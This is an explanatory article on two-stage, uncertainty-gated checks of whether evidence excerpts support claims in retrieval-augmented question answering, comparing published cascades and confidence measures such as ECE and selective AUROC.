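# Checking evidence excerpts cheaply and reading the full context only when the check is unsure

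## What is an uncertainty-gated evidence check, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An uncertainty-gated evidence check tests whether a document supports a claim in two stages. The first stage reads only a short passage from the document and returns a verdict with a confidence level. That verdict stands unless confidence is low, in which case a second stage, which uses more computation, reads the surrounding document and decides again. The procedure suits question-answering systems built on large language models, which often draw one answer from many documents and pass short passages between their components instead of the documents themselves.

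A passage can be accurate and still give a false impression of its source. A trial report may state a striking result in one sentence and restrict it to a small group of patients in the next. A system given only the first sentence would miss the restriction. Reading the whole report every time would usually reveal it, but the processing required grows with the number and length of the documents. The two-stage check is meant to read the full document only when the short passage leaves doubt.

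### From question to excerpt

Most of these systems start from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the language model the best-matching passages along with the user's question. One search is often not enough when the answer combines facts from several places. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a common remedy. A language model splits the question into simpler sub-questions, the system searches for each one and merges the results, and another model scores the merged passages again for relevance. Only the top few passages go to the model that writes the answer.

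The pipeline in *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) is similar. It cuts twenty candidate passages to five, and a single final call to the language model combines the evidence from all the sub-questions. *ComposeRAG* (2025) adds a rewriting step. A sub-question such as "Where was he born?" makes no sense on its own, so the system fills in the name from an earlier answer, which lets later components search and answer independently. This is risky because an early answer based on a bad passage becomes part of the next sub-question.

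Systems work with passages partly because source material may be longer than a model can take in at once, so they must either select from it or process it in parts over several steps (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025, *VeriTrail*). Each extra step in which a model writes something is another chance for an error to enter and spread. One process in the *VeriTrail* study produced over 100,000 intermediate outputs, far too many to compare with every claim in the final answer.

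Short passages also help human readers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a clinical question-answering system that attaches a verbatim quote to each claim, so a clinician can verify an answer without opening the source guideline.

### The parts of the check

An excerpt is a short passage that a system passes on as evidence for a claim. It entails the claim if a careful reader would conclude from the excerpt that the claim is true. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson) applies this standard to "fully supported" claims and excludes any inference that needs assumptions or outside knowledge. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) counts a claim as unsupported if the supplied evidence does not entail it, even if the claim is true.

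The local check is the first stage and uses little compute. It estimates the probability *p* that the excerpt entails the claim. The verdict is "supported" if *p* is above one half and "not supported" otherwise. The confidence of the verdict is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so a *p* of 0.05 gives a "not supported" verdict with a confidence of 0.95. The full read is the second stage. It uses more compute and checks the same claim against the whole document or a much larger part of it.

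Between the two stands the gate, a rule that compares the confidence with a fixed threshold *t*:

- if max(*p*, 1 − *p*) ≥ *t*, the local verdict stands;
- if max(*p*, 1 − *p*) < *t*, a full read follows.

The escalation share is the fraction of excerpts that the gate sends on for a full-context reading. Raising the confidence threshold increases this share and the compute used. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches observed accuracy, so that verdicts given at 0.9 confidence are correct nine times in ten.

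### An invented example

Suppose that a user asks whether a certain drug prevents relapses. The drug and the trial here are invented. The trial report contains these two sentences:

> The drug cut relapses by 40%. This reduction occurred only in patients under 40, and across all patients there was no difference between the drug and placebo.

The search component returns the first sentence alone, and the system must now test claims against it.

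| Claim | Verdict on the excerpt | Verdict on the document |
|---|---|---|
| The drug cut relapses by 40% across the trial's patients. | Supported | Not supported |
| The drug cut relapses by 40% in patients under 40. | Not supported | Supported |

The first row shows a misleading excerpt, meaning one that entails the claim even though the full source document does not support it. The local check interprets the excerpt correctly. Anyone who saw only that sentence would think it described the whole trial.

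If the gate's threshold is 0.9 and the local confidence is 0.7, the system opens the report, finds the age restriction and can reverse the verdict. If the local confidence is 0.97, the system puts the claim straight into the answer. This confident false acceptance is a serious possibility because the excerpt contains no sign of the missing sentence.

The second row shows the opposite fault, an excerpt that contains too little. Zhang and colleagues measured how common this is using fourteen models and 222 synthetic questions on four clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verbatim quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figure rose to 85.1% when the researchers searched for better quotes in the guideline sections the model had read, so much of the missing support was already in the source.

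The judge in that experiment was a language model that received only the question, the claim and the quotes. It was in effect a local check without a gate. It could detect quotes that did not fully support the claim, but a misleading quote would have passed as full support.

Accepting an unsupported claim does more harm than rejecting a supported one. According to do Rosario and Atef, a wrong rejection leads to a retry, a further check or a hedge in the answer, whereas a wrong acceptance gives the user a false statement that the system has approved.

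### When missing context matters

Every excerpt leaves out some context, and most omissions are harmless. If the invented report also named the twelve hospitals that took part, leaving out their names would change nothing. A useful definition has to distinguish this kind of omission from leaving out the age restriction.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose that missing context matters only if including it would change the verdict. They study claims that software extracts from longer answers. One of their examples is "John Smith supports government regulations", extracted from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and call the claim false, although the original sentence was accurate. Another example is the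 claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and secured Bush's presidency. It looks incomplete, but only one court fits, so naming it would not change the verdict.

To apply the criterion, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, gather evidence for each version separately, and compare the verdicts. This procedure can be adapted to excerpts by keeping the claim fixed and adding the context to the evidence instead. The claim is judged on the excerpt and again on the full document to see whether the verdict changes from "supported" to "not supported".

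This lets researchers label test cases without asking annotators whether a passage feels complete, a judgement that Metropolitansky and Larson consider subjective and hard to apply consistently. A running system cannot use it to identify unreliable excerpts in advance, because comparing the two verdicts requires reading the document. The gate therefore has to estimate the result of that comparison from the local check's confidence.

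The criterion can also miss evidence about the wrong person, as its authors acknowledge. For example, a page about a building designer called Miller may support the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. The verdict is "supported" with or without the context, but without it the evidence is about the wrong man. Agreement between verdicts is therefore too weak a test when users will read the cited evidence.

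In *MultiVerS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) criticised scientific fact-checking systems that extract a few sentences from a research abstract and then label a claim from those sentences alone. Their example is the claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms. The extracted sentence reports no evidence for discouraging ibuprofen, but only an earlier sentence in the abstract shows that the finding concerns COVID-19. An annotator went through 128 pairs of claims and evidence and found that 46 (36%) needed the rest of the abstract to justify the label.

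Those 46 cases cover any excerpt that was insufficient on its own, not only misleading excerpts that support a claim the document does not, so their share is not a rate of misleading excerpts. Wadden and colleagues also compared models by F1, a measure that combines the share of a model's verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A model trained to label claims from extracted sentences scored 90.7 where the evidence was self-contained and 70.0 where it depended on context. A model trained on full abstracts, but given only the extracted sentences at test time, fell from 68.7 to 23.1, mainly because it gave no verdict on most of the context-dependent cases. Wadden and colleagues infer that the first model had learned to give verdicts on insufficient evidence. A local check trained on isolated sentences could learn to do the same, and it would then seldom produce the uncertainty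 signal that a gate needs.

### The trade

Checking excerpts alone takes little compute, but it lets misleading excerpts through. Reading every document would catch many of them, but it would give up most of the compute that using excerpts saves. In a hypothetical example, a system checks 1,000 excerpts of 50 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), each from a different document of 10,000 tokens. Checking only the excerpts means processing 50,000 tokens, while reading every document means processing 10 million. A gate that escalates 20% of the excerpts to a full read processes 2.05 million tokens in total, about a fifth as many as reading everything.

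The saving in this calculation depends only on how many excerpts the gate sends on, but the protection against misleading excerpts depends on which ones it sends. The compromise is a good one if most of the misleading excerpts are among the 200 that receive a full read. If most are among the other 800, the system does 200 full reads and still keeps its worst errors.

A full read can also go wrong. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model that reads a long context in one pass may overlook subtle contradictions, and therefore argues for examining smaller pieces first.

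### Three kinds of escalation

In the literature, "escalation" after an uncertain first verdict can mean reading more of the same document, using a stronger model, or looking for new sources. Results for one kind of escalation do not necessarily hold for the others, and the drug example shows why.

The system gets more context by going back to the text around the excerpt, where the age restriction is. Yu and colleagues' method is close to this design. It checks each claim against overlapping chunks of the retrieved text and then against all of that text, and their list of likely failures includes claims that are "locally entailed, globally overridden". However, the method has no gate, so every claim goes through both stages.

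Other systems widen the excerpt before it is checked. *SPIRE* (2026) adds neighbouring parts of the document until the passage reaches a set length, on the ground that a single sentence is often precise but underspecified. *EidosDoc* (2026) attaches nearby cells and headings to values from tables, since "3.20" means nothing without its row and column. Widening the excerpt would fix the drug example, where the restriction is in the next sentence, but would probably fail if the restriction came ten pages later.

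**A stronger model.** In do Rosario and Atef's method, a cheap specialised model checks each claim, and its verdict is accepted if it is confident. Otherwise, the claim goes to GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model. The cheap model costs about $0.05 per thousand claims and the frontier model $8.93. Both receive the same claim and evidence. The stronger model can correct a misreading, but in the drug example it would see the same single sentence and correctly find that it entails the claim.

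Some systems search for new sources when they need more evidence. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets a model give a verdict if it is confident, or write another web search query if it is not. Earlier systems ran a fixed number of searches, however simple the claim was. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a related method, FLARE, which searches when a model produces its next sentence with low confidence. In *MedSNIP* (2026), a verifier for medical statements collects up to three passages per query over several rounds and may abstain if the evidence is still insufficient.

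A further search might find another study of the drug that showed no benefit, or a press release that repeats the 40%, and it may not involve opening the original report. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared an agent modelled on FIRE with a single search on two small sets of claims. With the agent, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on the set of 63 claims and fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on the set of 55.

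Some systems combine these routes. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audit the reports of automated research agents with an entailment model that needs little compute, followed by a language model. If a claim fails against the documents it cites, they test it again against everything the agent retrieved, to find out whether the agent invented the claim or cited the wrong page. Only rejected claims are retested, so the second test can't catch a claim that the first wrongly accepted.

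## How do such cascades work step by step, and what do published systems escalate to?

A cascade is a series of checks in which each later check uses more resources and handles only the cases that earlier ones left unresolved. Published cascades for checking claims mostly follow the same procedure, but they differ in what the second stage adds, which determines whether that stage could correct a misleading excerpt.

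### The general procedure

The gate described above compares the confidence of the local verdict with one threshold. Some systems instead set two thresholds on *p*, the estimated probability of entailment. With a lower threshold *a* and an upper threshold *b*, the procedure is:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, search the source for the passage that matches it best. This passage is the excerpt.
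3. Run the local check on the claim and the excerpt to obtain *p*.
4. Accept the claim if *p* ≥ *b* and reject it if *p* ≤ *a*. If *p* falls between the two, escalate the claim to the second stage and adopt the verdict given there.
5. Combine the verdicts on the claims into a verdict on the answer.

A single confidence threshold *t* is the special case in which *b* = *t* and *a* = 1 − *t*. Separate thresholds let a designer require more certainty for accepting a claim than for rejecting it. A designer can also drop the lower threshold, *a*, so that the first stage can accept claims but never reject them.

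*When to Trust the Cheap Check* gives this form some theoretical backing. It pairs an easy but noisy check, such as whether a model's repeated answers agree, with a reliable one that takes more effort, such as having the user inspect the output. Across a population of cases, the best policies for choosing between them have two thresholds. The argument assumes that the second check can establish whether an output deserves trust. In an evidence cascade, that is true only if the second stage is given the text that settles the question.

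Suppose an answer makes two claims about the invented drug trial, and the search returns "The drug cut relapses by 40%" as the excerpt for both. The local check gives 0.97 to the claim that the drug cut relapses by 40% across the trial's patients, and 0.45 to the claim that it did so in patients under 40. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.80, the first claim passes without a full read. The second gets a full read, which reveals the age restriction and confirms the claim. This restriction also makes the first claim wrong, but the procedure does not recheck it because it decides each claim separately.

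Mistakes in step 2 can do more harm than mistakes at the gate. Zhan and colleagues tested their system on FEVER, a collection of claims for checking against Wikipedia, and varied only how similar a passage had to be to the claim to be considered. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.4 to 0.7 cut accuracy from 95.2% to 80.3%. A second stage that works from the same passages as the first cannot recover evidence that the search discarded.

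### Combining the scores of several passages

A claim often comes with several excerpts, so a system needs a rule for merging their scores. The simplest rule accepts the claim if any one excerpt supports it. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) object in *SURE-RAG* that this rule can wrongly accept an answer that depends on two facts when the search found only one. Averaging the scores gives a single excerpt too little weight, so one decisive contradiction gets lost among irrelevant passages.

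Qiu and colleagues' alternative uses a small entailment model to score each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral. A logistic regression then uses features of these scores, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the disagreement between passages, to give a verdict of supported, refuted or insufficient. On a benchmark of 4,026 examples built from questions that need facts from more than one passage, it reached an average F1 of 0.908 across the three verdicts, against 0.652 for averaging the same entailment model's scores. A model given all the passages joined together scored 0.889, so most of the improvement seems to come from considering the passages jointly, by either method.

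SURE-RAG also has a gate. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the probability of support and answers only if the result clears a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, with no second stage. When the system answered only 30% of the questions, the share of its answers that lacked support fell from 25.9% to 16.4%. The benchmark is harsh, since four of its five kinds of example are unsupported by design. Even so, a cascade with the same gate would have accepted the remaining unsupported answers without reading the full context.

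A system that checks claims separately also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. In its tests on two outside datasets, *MedSNIP* counts an answer as false if any part of it is false. Zhan and colleagues instead report the proportion of claims that failed. The strict rule suits a system that must approve or block an answer, while a developer can use the proportion to measure how unreliable a research agent is.

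### A stronger model with the same passages

Zhan and colleagues built their claim verifier for DeepHalluBench, a benchmark that measures the errors of automated research agents. The verifier cuts documents into chunks of 15 sentences, a length they chose after trying 1 to 20. It discards chunks that are too dissimilar to the claim and keeps the best five of the rest. A small entailment model then compares the claim with these chunks. If it finds entailment with confidence above 0.99, the claim counts as supported. Every other claim goes to DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model, for judgment.

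This gate has no lower threshold, so the cheap model can accept a claim on its own but can't reject one. One supporting chunk is enough for acceptance, so any of up to five chunks could mislead the model into wrongly accepting a claim.

To measure what the cheap model contributed, Zhan and colleagues ran it on 659 claims from FEVER and 279 from SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims for checking against research abstracts. Its accuracy depended heavily on its confidence:

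| Confidence of the cheap model | FEVER claims | Accuracy | SciFact-Open claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 261 | 98.5% | 111 | 90.1% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 93 | 86.0% | 42 | 71.4% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 25 | 68.0% | 13 | 84.6% |

The cheap model settled about 40% of the claims in each set. The complete cascade scored 94.0% on FEVER, against 93.3% when the judge handled every claim. On SciFact-Open, the scores were 86.2% and 85.9%. The differences are four or five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open, too few to show that the cascade is more accurate than the judge. But the cascade appears to have avoided about 40% of the calls to the judge with little or no loss of overall accuracy.

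The errors above 0.99 matter more for a gate. The accuracies imply 4 wrong verdicts among 261 on FEVER and 11 among 111 on SciFact-Open. These should all be false acceptances, since the first-stage model can only accept. At the same threshold, the error rate was more than six times as high on SciFact-Open's scientific claims as on FEVER. Zhan and colleagues do not say how many errors came from chunks that lacked decisive context and how many from the model misreading a sufficient chunk.

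They conclude that the cheap model is at least as reliable as the judge on clear-cut claims, but their figures don't compare the two on the same claims. The cheap model was 98.5% accurate on the FEVER claims it was surest about, while the judge was 93.3% accurate on all the FEVER claims, including the hard ones. The judge's accuracy on the easy claims was probably higher than 93.3%.

If the judge gave the same verdicts on the other 398 FEVER claims whether or not the cheap model ran first, the difference between the two totals must come from the 261 claims that the cheap model settled. This gives a rough estimate that the judge would have been right on 252 or 253 of those claims, compared with 257 for the cheap model. The judge might have corrected all four of the cheap model's errors while making eight or nine of its own, or it might have repeated all four. The experiment therefore doesn't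 show how many confident false acceptances the judge would have prevented by checking those claims too.

Even a perfect judge would have seen only the selected chunks, as in the cascade of do Rosario and Atef. DeepHalluBench also instructs its judge to choose "supported" when a case is ambiguous. This is a cautious choice for a benchmark meant to avoid accusing research agents unfairly, but it would let more unsupported claims through in a system that screens answers for users.

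Only rejected claims get a further check. For claims with citations, this is the wider search described above. Agents also write reflections and inferences that no single source states, so if a rejected claim comes from an intermediate step and cites nothing, the verifier compares it with up to ten similar claims that passed earlier. The risk is that a wrongly accepted claim joins the store of accepted claims and can later help an unsupported claim pass.

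### New sources from the web

*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) describes Atomic+Search, which checks scientific claims using both thresholds. A language model first splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words, each stating one relation. The system divides the source document into overlapping windows of about 420 characters and picks the window closest in meaning to each fact. MiniCheck-7B, a compact model built to test claims against evidence, then estimates the probability that the window supports the fact.

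A fact that scores 0.80 or more counts as supported, and one that scores 0.25 or less counts as refuted. Scores in between trigger a web search limited to trusted sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization. The system adds a summary of the results to the original window, and MiniCheck-7B scores the fact again. Vinod took these thresholds from a separate calibration study of MiniCheck, in which most ambiguous cases scored between them.

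A probability of support below the lower threshold can mean that the window either contradicts the fact or does not mention it. If the supporting sentence is in another window, the system may therefore label the fact as refuted without searching further.

On BIONLI-300, a set of 300 biomedical claims that each come with a research abstract, many facts scored higher after the search than before it. That is useful for finding out whether a fact is true, but a user who follows a citation wants to know whether the cited document supports the fact, and another website can't supply that support. Atomic+Search falls back on "not enough information" when the web and the document conflict, but this doesn't help when the web covers a fact that the document doesn't mention.

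After the search, a second language model receives the original claim, the whole document and the lists of supported and refuted facts, and it gives the final verdict. Atomic+Search therefore includes something like a full read, but it does this for every claim, however confident MiniCheck-7B was. This is practical because the documents are short: abstracts in two of the test sets and five joined Wikipedia sentences in the third.

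Vinod removed one component at a time on BIONLI-300:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 66.7% |
| Without web search | 62.0% |
| Without splitting claims into facts | 60.3% |
| Majority vote over the facts instead of the final model | 52.1% |

MiniCheck alone, applied to whole sentences, scored 60.7%, so splitting the claim and searching the web did more harm than good when a majority vote made the decision. A likely reason is that a false claim often contains several true facts, which outvote the false one. Replacing the final model with a majority vote caused the largest drop in the experiment, 14.6 points, which Vinod attributes to the loss of careful aggregation. But it also removed the only component that had access to the whole document when reaching a verdict. The experiment can't separate these two effects, and the second is the one relevant to misleading excerpts. Vinod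 also doesn't report how often the final model overruled a fact that MiniCheck-7B had marked as supported.

The complete system scored highest on all three test sets, though only narrowly on BIONLI-300, where GPT-5 Mini with ordinary web search reached 65.8%. Vinod reports that only "a minority" of facts triggered a search but gives no figure, so we can't calculate how much the gate saved.

*MedSNIP* applies its confidence check repeatedly. Its "snippets" are groups of related clauses from the answer being checked, not passages of evidence. For each snippet, a language model writes a search query, reads the results from Google and PubMed, and returns a verdict with a confidence score. The system accepts a verdict of true or false if the score reaches the threshold. Otherwise the model writes another query using the evidence gathered so far, for up to five rounds. If no verdict is confident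 enough, a final prompt steers the model towards abstaining.

The extra searching hardly improved the verdicts. On the test data, F1 for false statements was 0.497 with retrieval, when the system decided 97% of the cases, and 0.491 for a single call to the model without retrieval. A threshold of 0.90 raised F1 to 0.552, but the system then left 39% of the cases undecided. The higher score excludes those cases, while the single call's 0.491 covers every case, so the two are not directly comparable. A variant that sent uncertain cases back to the single call improved results on the development data but not on the test data.

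Repeating the check may also let more errors past the threshold than a single round would. The loop stops at the first verdict that clears the threshold, so a wrong verdict can have up to five chances to do so.

The two systems described so far read some evidence before deciding whether to look for more. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), the model instead first judges a claim from memory, and two measures then determine what happens next.

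The first measure, certainty, is the gap between the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false" as its next word. Certainty is 1 if the two most likely words express the same verdict. For the second measure, consistency, the model writes some explanations assuming that the claim is true and others assuming that it is false. A separate entailment model estimates how strongly the two groups contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction. A model that has learned the capital of Australia should name Canberra under both assumptions. But vague explanations also avoid contradiction, so a high consistency score does not prove that the model has learned the relevant fact.

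Each measure has a threshold, which gives four routes:

| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| **High certainty** | Answer from memory | Search for the point on which the explanations disagree |
| **Low certainty** | Ask the model what it is missing, then search for that | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

A gate that used certainty alone would accept the claims in the top right cell, but the consistency measure sends them to a search. For these claims, a search aimed at the disagreement outperformed the general repeated search on all three test sets, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.58 on scientific claims. The evidence is unclear for claims with low certainty and high consistency, because the paper's text and its table assign the scores to opposite methods on two of the three sets.

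Wang and colleagues compared the whole system mainly with FIRE, a method by Xie and colleagues that searches when the model's stated confidence is low. With GPT-4o, the system had a higher F1 than FIRE on false claims that need four linked pieces of evidence (0.76 versus 0.66), but with the smaller Mistral-7B it had a lower F1 on false scientific claims (0.53 versus 0.57).

They also measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The combined measure had a lower error than the model's stated confidence in all 15 pairings of model and dataset, but consistency alone had a lower error than the combined measure in 9 of them. This weakens the claim that both parts are needed for calibration. None of these tests used an excerpt at the first stage, so they don't show whether explanations written under opposite assumptions would expose a misleading one. Such an excerpt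 might keep both explanations consistent and wrong.

### The same model with added information

*Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model for both stages and gives it more to read at the second. For each multiple-choice medical question, the model first writes out its reasoning without choosing an answer. It then judges each option against that reasoning alone and labels it true, false or unknown.

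When the model labels an option "unknown", the system searches for definitions of that option in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms. It uses no numerical threshold. The model then judges all the options for that question again, including those on which it had given a definite verdict. A cascade over documents could do the same. If it opened the drug trial's report because the model was unsure about the claim on patients under 40, it would also recheck the claim about all patients, on which the model had been confident.

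With GPT-5.5, the first pass labelled 95 of 3,996 options as unknown, and the second pass got 64 of those right. Overall accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, a net gain of about 168 options, so roughly 100 of the net corrections must have come from options with a definite first verdict. This suggests that rechecking definite verdicts improves accuracy, though there are reasons to doubt it.

The results for a second model, DeepSeek-R1, do not fit the stated procedure. Only 14 of its options were unknown, so the second pass should have covered at most 14 questions, or 56 options. But accuracy rose by 2.3 points, or about 92 options, so some of the gain must have come from something else. The same could be true of GPT-5.5.

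The second-stage prompt also tells the model that exactly one option is correct, a hint that isn't available when checking claims about a document. Ranjan and colleagues ran a control in which the model reconsidered its verdicts without the definitions, and only one of 400 verdicts changed from wrong to right. However, if options were unknown at the same rate as overall, about ten of those 400 would have been unknown, so the control tested few such cases.

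### The systems compared

When a verdict on an excerpt is uncertain, none of these systems gives the same model the excerpt's source document. Ranjan and colleagues keep the same model but add definitions from outside. Vinod's final model reads the document for every claim, and Yu and colleagues' RT4CHART rechecks every claim against all the retrieved text. The shares in the table show how selective each gate was on its own task, but they do not predict how many excerpts a system would escalate if it read the full document only when the excerpt check was unsure.

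| System | First stage | Signal | Threshold | Escalates to | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHalluBench verifier (Zhan and colleagues) | Entailment model on up to five chunks of 15 sentences | Confidence in entailment | Accepts above 0.99 | Language-model judge with the same chunks | About 60% of claims |
| Atomic+Search (Vinod) | MiniCheck-7B on one window of about 420 characters | Probability of support | Escalates between 0.25 and 0.80 | Web search, then MiniCheck-7B again | "A minority" of facts |
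| *MedSNIP* | Language model with the results of one search | Stated confidence | 0.85 or 0.90 in the reported tests | Further searches, up to five rounds in all | 39% of test cases still undecided at 0.90 |
| Certainty and consistency (Wang and colleagues) | Language model from memory | Word probabilities and agreement between explanations | One for each measure, values not given | One of three kinds of web search | Not given |
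| Medical option checker (Ranjan and colleagues) | Language model on its own written reasoning | The label "unknown" | None | Same model with clinical definitions | 2.4% of options trigger it (GPT-5.5) |
| SURE-RAG (Qiu and colleagues) | Entailment model on each passage | Probability of support minus a penalty for uncertainty | Tuned on development data | Nothing, since the system abstains | None |

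## Does the local check's confidence show where it is wrong?

The gate escalates the excerpts on which the local check is least confident. It therefore catches errors only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this, since a well-calibrated check can give every verdict the same confidence. Nor is good calibration required, since a badly calibrated check can still give all its wrong verdicts lower confidence than its right ones.

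### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the mean confidence with the share of verdicts that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

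Here *n*ₖ is the number of verdicts in bin *k* and *N* is the total. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented verdicts, without the empty bins.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

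The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.075, which is fairly low. But ECE averages over every bin, so it can be low even when the check is overconfident in the one range where the gate accepts verdicts. Here, seven of the 50 verdicts in the top bin are wrong, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would accept all seven.

Selective AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about errors. The table has 76 right verdicts and 24 wrong ones, which make 1,824 pairs. If all verdicts in a bin have the same confidence, the right verdict ranks higher in 899 pairs and ties in 586, so selective AUROC is (899 + 293) / 1,824, or 0.65.

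Two more invented checks, each right on 80 of 100 excerpts, show that a check can do well on ECE and badly on selective AUROC, or the reverse. The first gives every verdict a confidence of 0.80. Its ECE is zero, but its selective AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can separate its errors from its right verdicts. The second gives 0.99 to its right verdicts and 0.95 to its wrong ones. Its mean confidence of 0.98 is far above its accuracy, so its ECE is 0.18, but its selective AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.97 would escalate exactly the 20 errors. Although the second check is overconfident, it is a much better first stage if the designer finds the right threshold.

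### Where the confidence comes from

A classifier trained to test claims, such as MiniCheck-7B in Vinod's system, directly outputs a probability for each verdict. AlignScore is another small model of this type. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) tested AlignScore on long answers to 76 questions. Language models wrote the answers, given three Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4o split them into individual claims. AlignScore then estimated how well the passages supported each claim, with an ECE of only 0.05.

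More than 40% of the claims scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so a gate would have had doubtful cases to escalate. According to one passage, most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days. The claim that this is the best time to harvest them scored 0.61 because it was not in the passage.

The result is limited by its support labels, which came from a language model with web search. When two people labelled 100 of the claims, they agreed on only 78. Fadeeva and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.856 for AlignScore, but this measures how well the score separates supported claims from unsupported ones, whereas a selective AUROC would measure how well confidence separates AlignScore's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

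A generative model also assigns a probability to each token it writes. Wang and colleagues' certainty measure uses the probabilities of the words "true" and "false", while other scores use the probabilities of the words in the claim itself. The table shows Fadeeva and colleagues' results for claims written by a small Llama model. The labels here record whether each claim was true. PR-AUC measures how well a score picks out false claims, and random scores would get about 0.06 because about 6% of the claims were false.

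| Score | ECE | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (based on the average log-probability of the tokens) | 0.18 | 0.056 |
| Probability of all the claim's tokens together | 0.72 | 0.058 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its own claim | 0.94 | 0.117 |

The best-calibrated score in this table was no better than chance at finding false claims, while the worst-calibrated score was about twice as good as chance. Because 94% of the claims were true, the worst-calibrated score's ECE of 0.94 implies that it was close to zero for almost every claim. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have escalated practically every claim, even though the order of the scores gave some information about which claims were false.

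Confidence can also come from agreement between samples. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many such scores. Five language models each answered 900 prompts, 500 for biographies and 400 about science and geography, and then answered each prompt ten more times. The simplest score uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each of the other answers entails a claim, and averages those probabilities. A language model labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. Each claim is an assertion by the model that wrote it, so an AUROC for separating true claims from false ones is selective.

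The best AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 across the ten pairings of model and dataset. The simple score was best in three pairings and within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. Scores for whole sentences did worse, with a maximum of 0.716, which supports splitting answers into single claims before checking them.

PageRank was the best score for ranking claims in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on science and geography, but it was poorly calibrated. It links each claim to the answers that entail it and scores the claim by its position in the resulting network. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was consistently above 0.6, probably because the PageRank scores in a network add up to one, so each claim gets a small score however reliable it is. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that such scores are useful for ranking and filtering claims but not for estimating probabilities.

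Filtering by confidence still leaves some errors. When Bouchard and colleagues kept the more confident half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. By these figures, nearly a fifth of the wrong claims were in the half they kept.

The models in this comparison answered from memory and read no excerpt. A local check could apply the same idea by judging an excerpt several times, although this would multiply the computation it needs. Disagreement between the runs would suggest that the excerpt is hard to interpret. But a misleading excerpt can be easy to interpret, so every run could reach the same wrong verdict.

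Finally, a model can state its confidence as a number. In Bouchard and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence ranked claims less well than the better measures of agreement. However, its quality varies greatly between models. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to compare pairs of responses and give a probability for each verdict. GPT-6 Astra gave a confidence of 0.9 or more in 41% of its errors on one benchmark and 25% on another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 53% and 68%.

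### The JEV study

That paper is mainly about JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI sells as an online service. Li and co-authors work at Carnegie Mellon University, and they acknowledge funding from the university and a US federal agency, and free use of OpenAI's models. JEV takes instructions, a text and a list of permitted labels, and returns a probability for each label without an explanation. Li and co-authors treat the largest probability as JEV's confidence. The cascade by Do Rosario and Atef uses the same model as its first stage.

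The table shows how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones on different tasks. Where JEV compared two responses, the AUROC uses JEV's probabilities averaged over both presentation orders.

| Task | JEV's accuracy | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two responses (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 0.88 |
| Choosing between two answers in the same style (RM-Bench) | 85.4% | 0.84 |
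| Judging an answer against supplied evidence (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 0.83 |
| Choosing between two answers when the worse one is more elaborate (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 0.76 |
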